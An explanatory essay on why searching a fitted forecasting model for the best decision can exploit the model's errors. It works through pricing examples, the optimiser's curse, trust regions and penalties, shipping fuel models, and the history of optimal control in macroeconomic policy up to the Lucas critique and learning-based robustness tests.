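# Why optimising over a forecasting model can produce nonsense, and how structural constraints guard against it

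## How a search over a forecast goes wrong: the basic ideas

Optimising over a forecasting model is a way of making decisions in two steps. First, an analyst fits a function to past data so that it predicts an outcome from inputs, such as weekly sales from a price or inflation from an interest rate. Then a computer searches for the inputs with the best predicted outcome, and somebody acts on the result. Retailers use this method to set prices, economists to compare policies, and chemists to decide which compound to make next.

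A model can forecast well by every ordinary measure and still lead to absurd decisions when a computer searches it for the best option. The search picks options that the model's errors make look better than they are, often far from any data. The main defence is a structural constraint, which is a restriction that the analyst imposes from knowledge of the domain without waiting for the data to show it, such as that customers do not buy more because the price went up. Such constraints can work very well, but they rest on assumptions, and a false assumption adds its own error to the decision.

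The forecasting model is a function fitted to past records, which are called the training data. A lever is an input that the decision-maker can set, such as a price, unlike the weather, which is an input but not a lever. The optimiser is the procedure that searches over the levers. Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos (2022), in *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded*, describe the step from fitting to searching as an exchange of roles. Fitting varies the model's parameters while the inputs stay fixed, and the search then varies the inputs with the parameters fixed. This matters because fitting penalises the model for errors at the recorded inputs, whereas the search does not penalise errors at any input.

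### One product, one price

A shop buys a product at 4 a unit and sells it at price p. The shop does not know that true weekly demand is 200 − 10p units, which falls to zero at a price of 20. Weekly profit is (p − 4)(200 − 10p), which peaks at a price of 12, where the shop sells 80 units and earns 640. So far the shop has charged between 8 and 12.

Suppose an analyst fits a decision tree, a model that divides the range of prices into intervals and predicts one constant for each. With plenty of data and fine intervals, the tree is exact between 8 and 12. It has no further intervals above 12, so it predicts 80 units, the last value it learned, at every higher price. A second analyst fits the constant-elasticity curve 1000/p. This form is standard in economics and assumes that a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage. The curve stays within about 4% of true demand over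 the whole range of past prices, which would be an excellent fit for weekly sales data.

| Price | True profit | Tree's predicted profit | Curve's predicted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 480 | 480 | 500 |
| 10 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 12 | 640 | 640 | 667 |
| 14 | 600 | 800 | 714 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,280 | 800 |
| 40 | 0 | 2,880 | 900 |

If the software permits prices up to 20, the optimiser picks 20 under either model. The tree predicts a profit of 1,280 at that price, but the shop earns nothing. Without a limit the search never stops, because predicted profit always rises with price. The tree's profit rises by 80 for each unit of price, and the curve's profit, 1000 − 4000/p, keeps rising towards 1,000. The predicted gain over the 640 available at a price of 12 is model exploitation, a gain in predicted outcome that comes from the model's errors and does not appear in reality.

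The tree is also wrong below the range. At a price of 6 it predicts sales of 120 units and a profit of 240, but the true figures are 140 and 280. That error does no damage, because the search passes over any option that the model undervalues. Errors in both directions may cancel in a measure of average accuracy, but an optimiser picks the single point where the prediction is highest. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a model can fit almost perfectly overall and still lead to the worst possible choice.

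Both faults also occur in less tidy models. *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (2026) examined price cuts of 60% when the historical data had no cut deeper than 40%. A boosted-tree model predicted a tenth of the true gain, while a log-linear curve predicted 16.8 times the true gain when true demand departed from that curve.

The harm done by a model's error depends on whether the shop can experiment. If it can charge 20 for a week and count the sales, the error costs one week's profit, and the sales figures become training data. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the harder case, where a designer has a fixed data set and can't test anything before committing. Offline methods tend to avoid regions where the model is uncertain, whereas methods that can run new trials have reason to explore them, because the results improve the model.

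### Three ways to leave the sample

The usual check on a forecasting model is to hold back some of the past data, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the held-back cases, which statisticians call out-of-sample. But as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out, in the standard version of this test both sets of data come from the same distribution. When a forecast guides a decision, the cases it has to predict can fall outside that distribution in three ways.

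The future may differ from the past. If a rival opens across the street and the shop's demand falls to 160 − 10p, the best price becomes 10, with a profit of 360, and a shop that stays at 12 earns 320. The model was right when the analyst fitted it. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) traces the failure of inflation forecasts in 2021 mainly to the choice of past years in the sample. Its benchmark was a simple statistical model that forecasts inflation from past inflation. Adding back the forecast errors of 1978–1979 closed much of the gap, and so did fitting the model to 1973–1980 alone. But to make either change at the time, a forecaster had to judge that 2021 would resemble the 1970s.

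The search may choose an action that nobody has taken, such as the price of 20. The model must then extrapolate, which means predicting for inputs outside the region that the training data cover. That region has no definite edge, because a price can take any value and a finite record leaves almost every exact price untried. It doesn't matter, for example, that the shop has never charged exactly 9.37. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) therefore examines whether there are enough data nearby, and how far a given model carries information from one point to another. A straight line uses every point in the record for each prediction, whereas a tree uses only the points in the same interval, so the same gap in the data can be harmless for one and serious for the other.

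*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* reports work by Andrews and colleagues, who trained economic models of risk preference and black-box algorithms to predict how people choose among lotteries in one setting, then tested them in another. The black-box algorithms predicted better within a setting, but the economic models predicted better across settings. The economic models had this advantage specifically when the two settings used different lotteries, which required extrapolation.

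Acting on a model can also end the decision-making practices that produced its data. The shop's manager used to raise prices before holidays, so high prices in the data coincide with busy weeks. This is an example of confounding, where an unrecorded cause, here the holiday, affects both the lever and the outcome. Once software sets the price, a price of 11 no longer signals a holiday, and the forecast fails even though the shop has charged that price dozens of times. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that a model fitted to pooled past data obscures the decisions that shaped those data and becomes unreliable when those decisions change. In its example from criminal courts, a risk model fitted to older cases overestimates the danger that defendants pose now if recent bail reforms or support services have lowered the chance of rearrest.

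People also respond to the new policy, as customers do when they learn to wait for the software's discounts. Computer scientists study this as performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a repeating cycle in which someone fits a model, uses it, and so shifts the distribution it was fitted to. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that in practice these shifts occur alongside others that the decision-maker did not cause, such as those due to seasons and market movements. A shop that sees sales fall after installing the software would have trouble telling whether the software caused the drop.

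Held-back data cannot show how a decision nobody made would have turned out. The shop can hold back last March's data and check its sales forecast against it, but it cannot check the forecast for a price of 20, because nobody charged 20 that month. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes the one well-founded way around this. If past decisions were random, with known probabilities, an evaluator can take the cases in which the old decision matches the new policy and weight each by the inverse of that decision's probability. The probability of charging 20 was zero, so there are no cases to weight. Analysts then commonly use the forecasting model itself to estimate the gain from the new decision. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that fitted a model, optimised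 a decision over it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used a fitted model to estimate the improvement, and 35 of those used the same model they had optimised over.

### The optimiser's curse

The chosen option can disappoint even when the model is unbiased and the search stays within the range of the data. Suppose the shop is choosing among ten package designs, each of which would truly earn 640 a week. It runs a trial of each, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. The shop picks the design with the highest reading, which is about 655 on average. With 1,000 designs, it would be about 672.

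Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When all n options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the overestimate is the expected maximum of the n errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures of 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which yields 3.24 for 1,000 options. The overestimate grows slowly, roughly doubling as the number of options rises from ten to 1,000.

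For the general proof, call the option with the highest estimate A and the truly best option B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's estimate minus its true value is at least B's estimate minus its true value. If the estimates are unbiased, B's difference averages zero, so A's averages zero or more.

The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best-looking one is then more likely to be the best. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) acknowledges that a simulation error led the original paper to overstate this effect. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share an error. If a single mistaken assumption about the size of the market raises every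 design's estimate equally, choosing the highest does not add to that error.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision-maker states beforehand what values are plausible, treats each estimate as a noisy signal, and pulls it towards the prior expectation by an amount that depends on the noise. With a correct prior, the optimiser's curse disappears. Ben-Haim objects that this requires probability distributions, and often nobody has good ones.

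The optimiser's curse and extrapolation both end in a forecast that reality fails to match, but they affect profit differently and respond differently to more data. The shop with ten equal designs expected 655 and gets 640, but it loses nothing by its choice because any of the others would have earned the same. The shop that charges 20 loses its whole profit. The curse can also lead to a worse choice when some estimates are much noisier than others. If one design is worth 640 and known exactly, and another is worth 600 and measured with a standard deviation of 100, the worse design wins about a third of the time. Longer trials shrink the errors, and the curse with them. Another ten years of sales at prices between 8 and 12 would not change the tree's forecast, which would stay flat at 80 units.

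In a failure between these two, the error lies within the range of the data but does not shrink with more data. Bastani and colleagues construct an example. A lever runs from 0 to 1, and past decisions covered that range evenly and at random. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a peak just short of 1, then drops to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at 0.98 and its height is 100, the line's typical error (the root mean square) is about 8, so it fits well by ordinary standards. The optimiser picks 1, where the line predicts 99 but the true outcome is 0. Splitting the data, with one model fitted to choose the decision and another to evaluate it, corrects the ordinary optimiser's curse because the errors in the two halves are independent. It doesn't help here because both halves produce the same line.

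Bastani and colleagues admit that a cliff of that kind is contrived, but they argue that models with many inputs create far more opportunities for the same problem. To support this, they simulated refugee resettlement, where governments have used predicted employment to match people to cities. They built artificial data in which no assignment could do better than a random one, then applied the published method of matching and evaluation. The estimated gains were around 60%, while published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method could produce an estimate of that size when the true gain was zero. It does not show that the published gains were false, and one of the original teams has since produced estimates that do not depend on a model of the outcomes.

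### Where a constraint can act

An analyst who distrusts the search can restrict the form of the model, restrict the decisions the optimiser may return, or add a penalty to the objective.

In the pricing example, the obvious constraint on the model's form is a shape constraint, which restricts how the outcome may respond to a lever. The rule that demand never rises with price is among the safest in economics, but it does not help here because both models already obey it. The tree is flat above 12, and the curve slopes down everywhere. Adding a rule that nobody pays more than 25 only moves the tree's answer to just under 25, where the shop still sells nothing. A stronger rule, that each equal rise in price must lose at least as many sales as the one before, excludes both models. No model that obeys this rule and is right up to 12 can predict a higher profit above 12. But the rule also excludes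 every constant-elasticity curve, and such a curve may well be correct for some products. An even stronger constraint is to require a straight line. Fitting one to the data recovers 200 − 10p exactly, and the search is then safe at any price and any unit cost, as long as the line is right.

Restricting the decision is cruder and requires less economic knowledge. The shop caps the price at 12, the highest it has charged, and both models then return 12. The cap defines a trust region, a set of inputs around the training data to which the analyst confines the optimiser. Some papers call this a validity domain. The cap here comes from the shop's past prices rather than from knowledge of the trade, though in practice analysts often use both.

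A trust region for one lever is a pair of limits, but separate limits are not enough when there are several levers. In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (2022), Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues trained a neural network to predict critics' scores for wine from chemical measurements, then searched it for the wine with the highest predicted score. The search chose a wine with both high acidity and high pH. Each value was within its permitted range, but acidic wines have low pH, so the combination made no chemical sense. A trust region that considered the measurements jointly kept the answer close to real wines. Analysts have defined such regions using the convex hull of the data, classifiers that flag outliers, and the distance to the nearest recorded cases. Shi and colleagues argue against writing down every relation between variables by hand,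 because the relations may be complicated or unknown, and too many rules can exclude good answers along with bad ones.

A penalty lowers the score of options far from the data without ruling them out. Suppose the shop subtracts 20(p − 12)² from predicted profit at prices above 12. Under the tree model, predicted profit rises by 80 per unit of price, while the penalty rises at a rate of 40(p − 12), so the two rates balance at a price of 14. True profit there is 600, which is 40 below the best possible, a small loss compared with that from charging 20. The weight of 20 was arbitrary, however, and a weight of 5 would have let the price reach 20 again.

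### What a constraint costs

If the supplier now raises the unit cost to 8, true profit becomes (p − 8)(200 − 10p), and the best price is 14, with a profit of 360. The cap holds the shop at 12, where it earns 320, a ninth less than it could. The same cap lost the shop nothing a week earlier. With the penalty, the search over the tree model still picks 14, which is now the right price. This doesn't show that penalties are better than caps, because the penalised answer is 14 at either cost. It was too high at the old cost and is correct at the new one only by luck.

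Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between variance and bias. Variance is how much the fitted model, and the decision based on it, would change if chance had supplied a different set of records. Flexible models have high variance, especially where records are few. A constraint reduces variance by removing some of that flexibility, but where it does not match reality it introduces assumption-driven bias, a systematic error that more data will not remove. In the pricing example, the straight line and the constant-elasticity curve differ by at most about 4% between prices of 8 and 12, and ordinary week-to-week noise would hide that difference. Yet at a unit cost of 4, the line recommends a price of 12 and the curve sets no upper limit on the price, so the recommendation depends largely on which form the modeller chooses.

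Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, work out when assuming a form improves decisions. They compare three procedures. The first assumes no form and picks the decision that would have done best on average over the past records. The second fits an assumed family of distributions by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method, and then optimises over the fit. The third uses the same family but picks the parameters whose resulting decision would have done best on the records. With n records the noise shrinks like 1/√n, so the ranking depends on how large the error in the assumed form is relative to 1/√n. If the error is much smaller, the second procedure gives the best decisions and the first the worst. If it is much larger, the order reverses. If the two are similar in size, the first has the least bias, the second has the least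 variance, and no general ranking exists. The third procedure falls between the other two throughout. Lan and colleagues consider the case of similar sizes the most relevant in practice. Their theory also assumes that the decision does not alter the uncertain quantity, as when a shop decides how much to stock against a demand it cannot influence. It therefore covers noise and wrong forms but not the problem of the untried price.

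Simulated economies, where the experimenter knows the truth, provide evidence about untried conditions. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) trained several learned models on the ordinary course of such economies, then tested them under shocks of five standard deviations. The models' normalised errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08 on familiar paths. Under the shocks, the most flexible models' errors reached 3.3 to 3.8, while a simple linear model degraded far less. All the models had the same modest tuning, so the result describes standard practice rather than the best a flexible model could do. Training data generated from the economy's correct structure could fill the gap, but structure that was only approximately right could not.

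The most complete measurement of this tradeoff comes from shipping. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) predicted cargo ships' fuel use, treating speed as the variable a regulator might want to change. They matched hourly tracking data to the fuel reports required by European Union rules, fitted their models to data from 2019 and 2020, and tested them on 2021. The standard engineering calculation, in which engine power rises with the cube of speed, overpredicted the fuel use of dry bulk carriers by 6.5%. Every fitted model came within a few percent, whether it used only machine learning or kept some of the engineering assumptions.

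Then they changed the speed of every ship at sea by the same percentage and used each model to predict the new fuel total. The pure machine-learning models predicted almost the same total as before, and a few predicted that faster ships burn less fuel. They also used five models to calculate the costs and benefits of slowing the bulk carriers by 5% or 10%, with identical prices for fuel, carbon dioxide and time. The engineering calculation and a regression constrained to resemble it showed a net benefit from slowing down. The machine-learning models showed a net loss, as did a regression with the engineering form but free coefficients, even though that regression had been among the least biased models on the 2021 test.

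Extrapolation can distort predictions, because trees return a constant beyond the range of their data and neural networks continue in a straight line. Kasahara and colleagues tested whether this caused the flat response by training the models on fuel figures taken from the engineering formula. The tree-based models strayed from the formula only towards the ends of the speed range, which is too little to explain the flatness. Measurement error of plausible size did not explain it either.

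Adding a single constraint, that the engine's efficiency curve be level at its design load, restored the response to speed. The regression with that constraint and no intercept was nearly unbiased on the 2021 totals and responded to speed almost as the engineering calculation does. But when the coefficients were free, the data rejected the constraint for both bulk carriers and container ships. When the researchers held out the slowest or the fastest quarter of the bulk carriers, models that fixed the speed relation at its engineering form predicted them worse than models that estimated it. Allowing for wave resistance also cut the constrained regression's response to a reduction in speed to about a third of its previous size. Nobody has observed the whole fleet sailing 10% slower with everything else unchanged, so the engineering curve is a benchmark rather than a measurement. Kasahara and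 colleagues recommend the constrained model for questions about changes in speed but leave open whether the curve behind it is right.

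## Economic policy chosen with macroeconomic models

In the early 1970s economists began to search fitted macroeconomic models for the best policy, much as the shop searches for the best price. These models are sets of equations, fitted to quarterly national statistics, that predict variables such as a whole economy's output, prices and unemployment. The levers are those a government or central bank controls, including public spending, taxes and the money supply. Policymakers can't test a plan on a separate economy first, so an error in the model may do damage before anyone discovers it.

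The method, optimal control, came from engineering. It computes a setting for every policy lever in every quarter of a plan, because a policy adopted now may have most of its effect a year later. Pindyck (1973), in *Optimal Policies for Economic Stabilization*, demonstrated it on a ten-equation model of the United States, fitted to data from 1955 to 1967. He chose an ideal path for each variable he cared about. Consumption would grow by 4% a year, prices would rise by 2% a year, and unemployment would stay at 2%. He also set ideal paths for the levers, since abrupt changes in taxes or spending have drawbacks of their own. The penalty for each departure from an ideal path was the square of the departure, multiplied by a weight that Pindyck chose. The computer then worked backwards from the last quarter, finding the settings for each quarter that minimised the total penalty from then on. When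 the equations are linear and the penalties are squared, the solution is a formula that gives the best settings from the current state of the economy.

In one experiment, Pindyck let only the money supply vary, with the sole aim of keeping disposable income on its ideal path. Income followed that path almost exactly, but the money supply had to jump by $13 billion, almost 10%, in the first quarter and later contract. Its own ideal path rose by only $1.4 billion a quarter. In the model, a change in the short-term interest rate took at least two quarters to affect house-building, so moving income soon required a very large change in the money supply. In another experiment, he put heavier weights on prices and house-building, and the best plan began with a recession. Unemployment rose to about 7% in the first year before falling below 3% by the end.

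Pindyck drew what he called crude lessons for policy from these runs, for example that a policy instrument with delayed effects must be used in strong bursts. He also conceded that the feedback between wages and prices, which made inflation so hard to hold down, might be a weakness in the model. We cannot tell from the calculation whether a plan to start with a recession is good advice about the American economy or the result of one badly estimated equation.

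### A lever that swings ever wider

Sims (1974), in *Optimal Stable Policies for Unstable Instruments*, studied a fault that appears even when the model is exactly right. Let y be the distance of the outcome from its target, x the setting of the lever and u an outside disturbance. The lever acts partly at once and partly a quarter later:

y(t) = c·x(t) + x(t−1) + u(t)

Take c = 0.8, so that the delayed effect is larger than the immediate one. A policymaker who wants y to be zero in every quarter has to set

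x(t) = −1.25·[x(t−1) + u(t)]

Suppose a single disturbance of 1 arrives in the first quarter, with none after it. The policymaker cancels it by setting the lever to −1.25. In the second quarter, the policymaker must set the lever to +1.56 to cancel the delayed effect of the first setting, and in the third quarter to −1.95. Each setting is −1.25 times the one before, so after five years the lever is at about 87, although the outcome has been exactly on target throughout. Economists call this instrument instability, and Sims credits Robert Holbrook with pointing it out in 1972.

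Sims gives two reasons why economists would distrust explosive swings in the lever. Very large swings in the money supply might damage banks and securities markets, a harm that the objective leaves out. They would also magnify any small error in the model. Suppose the true immediate effect is 0.75 and the policymaker carries out the path planned with 0.8. The outcome then misses its target by 0.05 times the lever's setting. The miss is trivial in the first quarter, but by the fourteenth it is larger than the original disturbance, and after five years it is more than four times as large. Sims adds that the model's error may itself be large when an economist extends it to "historically unprecedented policy inputs". The shop's untried price raised the same problem, but here the search reaches untried settings gradually, through steps that each look modest.

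The natural remedy is to penalise movement in the lever. Sims shows that a small penalty works if the plan has no end date, but may fail if it has one. Without an end date, even a tiny penalty rules out the explosive path, because the penalty on the swings eventually outgrows everything else. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches a stable one. For a disturbance that nobody could forecast, that stable policy is x(t) = −0.8·[x(t−1) + u(t)]. After the same disturbance of 1, the outcome misses its target by 0.36, then −0.29, then 0.23, and the swings die away. The squared misses add up to 0.36, compared with 1 if the policymaker does nothing and 0 under the explosive policy.

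With a short plan, most of the harm from a wide swing comes after the end date, so the calculation does not count it. A policymaker who makes a new short plan every quarter therefore has reason to widen the swing each time, however wide it already is. Pindyck had noticed odd behaviour near the end of his plans and advised planning for an extra year or two and ignoring that part. But when the penalty is small, stability can require a far longer horizon. Sims instead proposed a constraint on the decision, requiring every lever to return to zero, or to its trend, for the last few periods of the plan. With c = 0.7, a six-period plan with this constraint almost exactly matched the best stable policy, but with c = 0.9 it took eighteen periods to get equally close.

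He then estimated how much control over the economy would be lost by requiring a stable policy. In an earlier article he had fitted American gross national product (GNP) to current and past values of the monetary base, which is currency plus bank reserves. If that estimate was right, holding GNP as steady as possible would make the base swing in cycles of about ten quarters, with the swings growing by 23% a quarter, or more than sixtyfold in five years. Compared with letting money grow at its historical trend, this policy would cut the standard error of GNP by 77%, while the best stable policy would cut it by 72%.

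Phillip Cagan and Anna Schwartz had used instrument instability to argue that central banks should give up discretion and follow a simple rule. Sims's figures are a good reply to the argument as they made it, because preventing the instability loses so little. The figures are weaker evidence that an active policy would have worked. Both percentages come from the same fitted equation that produced the policies, a practice that Bastani and colleagues found in many management papers. Sims's own statistical test also implied that past movements in the base had done nothing to stabilise GNP, so the 72% is for a kind of policy that was not in his data. He thought that uncertainty about the delays could only make the problem worse, and left open whether that uncertainty would make good policy extremely cautious.

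### The Ball Committee

Britain came close to officially adopting optimal control. Its government already searched for economic policies by hand. Budd's *The Debate on Fine-Tuning* (1975) describes how the government started from a forecast on unchanged policies and adjusted taxes or spending until the forecast looked better. Between the spring budgets of 1973 and 1975, it produced five major fiscal packages. According to Budd, optimal control would have required ministers' preferences to enter the calculation explicitly, and would have allowed for the uncertainty of the forecasts.

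Jeremy Bray, a Member of Parliament who had done research on the subject, pressed for it. Bray (1974), in *Predictive Control of a Stochastic Model of the U.K. Economy*, simulated the informal methods that British governments had used over the previous 25 years. The results resembled what had happened, and Bray offered them as a standard that optimal control would have to beat. In October 1975, the Treasury proposed an advisory committee on policy optimisation, according to the parliamentary record in Hansard (1975). Its chairman was R. J. Ball, head of the London Business School, and its members included the economist James Mirrlees and the econometrician Denis Sargan. Under its terms of reference, printed in Hansard's *Committee on Policy Optimisation*, the committee was to consider how far optimal control had developed as a tool for economic policy, and to recommend whether using it inside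 the Treasury would be feasible and valuable.

The committee's report came out in April 1978. *Optimal control of stochastic non-linear models* (Hall, Harnett and Stephenson, 1988), a later Bank of England paper, summarises the difficulties the committee identified. Economists did not know which model was correct, and it was hard to specify a suitable objective. People who understand policy also change their behaviour when policy changes, which makes it hard to calculate the effects of a new policy.

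Some politicians saw the need to state an objective as a merit. In a Commons exchange (Hansard, 1978), the opposition MP Terence Higgins praised the report and saw no reason why Treasury ministers should not state their aims explicitly and consistently. The government's cautious reply, in Hansard's *Policy Optimisation*, promised three professional economists to work mainly on research, more academic consultants and a stronger academic panel. Optimisation itself would "continue to be studied". The new money therefore went mainly into modelling and forecasting. Putting these first made sense if the committee's doubts about the models were right.

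### Optimisation as a test of the model

*Recent Developments in Policy Optimisation for an Open Monetary Economy* (Helliwell, 1979) explains why doubts about a model matter more once a computer searches it for the best policy. A powerful optimiser tries every combination of policy levers, right up to the model's limits. If a limit is looser in the model than in reality, the chosen policy will take full advantage of the error. Suppose a model of a small country lets the government borrow any amount abroad at today's interest rate. The equation may fit the past well because past governments borrowed little. An official who compares three or four moderate budgets will never notice the fault, but an optimiser will recommend borrowing on a scale that no lender would accept.

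Helliwell's other example is a model that wrongly gives some group static expectations, meaning that they expect tomorrow to be like today. The chosen policy will then "unmercifully exploit their gullibility". Suppose that, in a small model, unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point, because employers hire more when prices outpace the wages they have agreed. Suppose also that people in the model always expect last year's inflation to continue. A government that wants 3% unemployment then needs inflation to rise by two points every year. Starting from 2%, inflation reaches 4%, then 6%, and after ten years 22%, yet people in the model still underestimate it by two points each year. An optimiser that penalises unemployment heavily enough will choose something like this, and its predicted gain comes entirely from assuming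 that people never learn to expect rising inflation.

In a 1973 book that Helliwell quotes, Pindyck values optimisation for exposing features of a model that would otherwise stay hidden. In an article from the same year, Pindyck claims the method is useful both for planning policy and for understanding the model. Helliwell goes further, arguing that until economists have found and repaired a model's faults, optimisation is primarily a part of building models and not an established way of choosing policy. He adds that there is no clear way to tell when that work is finished. An absurd plan is good evidence of a fault, but a faulty model can also produce a believable plan, so a reasonable-looking plan is poor evidence that no fault remains.

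Ten years after the Ball report, Hall and colleagues still regarded uncertainty about the true structure of the economy as the main objection to optimal control. In most models of the time, economists could estimate the effects of government spending fairly well, but the effects of interest rates ran through the exchange rate and were very uncertain. A search that uses only the average estimates ignores this difference and may also rely heavily on interest rates. Hall and colleagues proposed a penalty that multiplies each policy instrument's distance from a baseline by the standard error of its effect, then squares the result. Moving an instrument the same distance therefore incurs a larger penalty when its effect is less certain.

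They also tested how a plan performs under random shocks. Using the Bank of England's model of about 600 variables, they chose government spending to keep Britain's current account with the rest of the world at zero from 1988 to 1990. The plan came close to zero when they ignored shocks. Over 500 simulations with shocks, the average result missed zero by three and a half times as much, because good and bad shocks do not cancel out in a non-linear model. Recomputing the plan to allow for this brought the average miss below the original figure. This correction covers only the kinds of shock that the model already describes, since all 500 simulations used the Bank's own equations.

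### The Lucas critique

Two years before the report, Robert Lucas had published the classic statement of the committee's difficulty about people who react to policy. *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) argued that the relations economists fit to past data will generally change when policy changes, so a model can forecast well under the old policy and still be useless for comparing new ones.

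The inflation model above can show the argument step by step, with one change. People are now sensible, and expect whatever inflation the government's policy produces on average. For years that average has been 2%, with unpredictable movements between 0% and 4%. Unemployment is 5% less any unexpected inflation, so in every year of the record

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − 2) = 7 − inflation

An analyst who knows nothing about expectations fits a line to inflation and unemployment and finds exactly this relation. The line predicts held-back years perfectly. The government asks for 3% unemployment, and the optimiser recommends 4% inflation. This works in the first year, because people still expect 2%. Once they come to expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5%, and the relation is now unemployment = 9 − inflation. If the analyst refits the model to the new data, the optimiser will recommend 6%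 inflation, and unemployment will again return to 5% once people expect that.

The 7 in the fitted line was the sum of 5, which depends on how the labour market works, and 2, which depended on the old policy, so it was not a fixed feature of the economy. The data could not separate the two parts because expected inflation never changed under the old policy, and another fifty years of that policy would not have helped. Inflation had been as high as 4% before, so the line was not being used outside the range of the data, but policy had never aimed for 4%.

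The critique applies only to some uses of such a model. The fitted line was accurate for a single unexpected year of 4% inflation, and it would keep forecasting well as long as the government kept to its old policy. It fails for a lasting change of policy, which is what an optimiser is usually looking for. The critique also does not establish how far any particular relation will shift, which depends on how strongly people's decisions depend on their expectations and how quickly they realise that policy has changed.

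Budd had drawn a related conclusion a year earlier. If households and firms are as well informed as the government, they will adjust to a shock such as a fall in world trade on their own. Much of the case for intervention then disappears, and the most useful thing a government can do is be predictable. Budd thought it implausible that people would deliberately ignore generally available information, but believed evidence should settle the question.

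### Forward-looking models and their own error

Economists replied to Lucas by building expectations into the model. In the example, they would model unemployment as 5% minus unexpected inflation, rather than fitting it directly to inflation, and require expected inflation to equal the inflation the policy produces on average. This structural constraint, called rational expectations, removes the false gain. Unemployment averages 5% under any steady policy, so an optimiser that penalises inflation at all will choose zero inflation.

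This approach is now standard. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026* (2026) announced the award to Robert Hall and Michael Woodford for models that replace statistical links between national totals with the decisions of individual households and businesses, who look ahead when they save or set prices. The government can therefore influence them by announcing its plans. According to the Academy, central banks and governments around the world now use models built this way.

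Rational expectations is a strong assumption, however, because it requires people to forecast as though they knew the equations of the economy and the policy that the central bank will follow. In *Learning, Expectations Formation, and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy*, Orphanides and Williams (2008) measured what happens to an optimal policy when this assumption is slightly false. They fitted a small quarterly model of the United States in which unemployment and inflation both depend partly on what people expect. In theory, the weight on expected unemployment had to be at least 0.5. Their estimate was 0.39, but its margin of error included 0.5, so they imposed 0.5. They then computed the interest-rate policy that minimises a loss equal to the variance of inflation, plus four times the variance of unemployment, plus the variance of changes in the interest rate.

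That calculation assumed rational expectations. For the test, they simulated the same economy with people who learn by re-estimating a standard statistical forecasting model each quarter, giving recent data more weight. At the benchmark speed of learning, the data these people use are about as old on average as in an ordinary regression on 25 years of records. Their typical error in predicting the next quarter's inflation is only about 6% larger than under rational expectations.

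The comparison included two simple rules, each with only two coefficients. Both raise the interest rate from its last value when forecast inflation is above target. One also responds to the level of unemployment and the other to its latest change. Orphanides and Williams chose these coefficients under rational expectations too, so the simple rules were not tuned for learning either. The losses below are averages over 10,000 simulated years.

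| Policy | Loss, rational expectations | Loss, slow learning | Loss, benchmark learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal control | 6.65 | 8.63 | 13.39 |
| Simple rule, level of unemployment | 6.97 | 8.17 | 9.78 |
| Simple rule, change in unemployment | 7.43 | 8.97 | 10.66 |

When the assumption holds, the optimal policy beats the better simple rule by about 5%. At the benchmark speed of learning, the optimal policy's loss doubles, while the simple rule's loss rises by 40%. Most of the extra loss comes from inflation, whose standard deviation rises from 1.84 to 2.75 points under the optimal policy but only from 1.88 to 1.99 under the simple rule.

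The optimal policy fails because it responds too weakly to inflation. After a shock that raises inflation by 1.3 points, it raises the interest rate by only about 0.3 points. Under rational expectations this is enough, because everyone understands that the central bank will later hold inflation a little below target, which restrains prices today. People who learn from data instead see inflation staying high and raise their forecasts, which pushes prices up further. The optimiser had found a way to control inflation with small rate changes that depended on the public understanding policy perfectly. Optimisation can exploit a model in which people understand too much as readily as one in which they are too gullible, which was Helliwell's concern.

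In 1988, Hall and colleagues saw no theoretical reason why a simple rule should survive a change in the model better than an optimal one, unless the rule was so ineffective that the change made little difference to its results. The 5% gap shows that the better simple rule was not ineffective in this economy. But another experiment by Orphanides and Williams supports part of the objection. They kept optimal control and rational expectations but gave unemployment and steady interest rates much less weight in the optimiser's objective than society gives them. The resulting policy reacts more strongly to inflation, and at the benchmark speed of learning its true loss was 10.23, between those of the two simple rules. So a large part of the simple rules' advantage seems to come from their firm response to inflation, which a complicated policy can share.

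The test is also lenient in some respects, because the simulated economy is identical to the model that produced the policies, apart from the way people forecast. Orphanides and Williams did vary the forecasts that the central bank uses, and the simple rules performed about as well. They acknowledge that nobody can prove a policy robust, because it may fail in an untried model. They recommend testing a few simple rules in many different models and keeping the ones that perform tolerably in all of them. This approach gives up some performance in the preferred model and accepts some bias in exchange for less dependence on any one set of assumptions.

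### Policy comparisons that need less of a model

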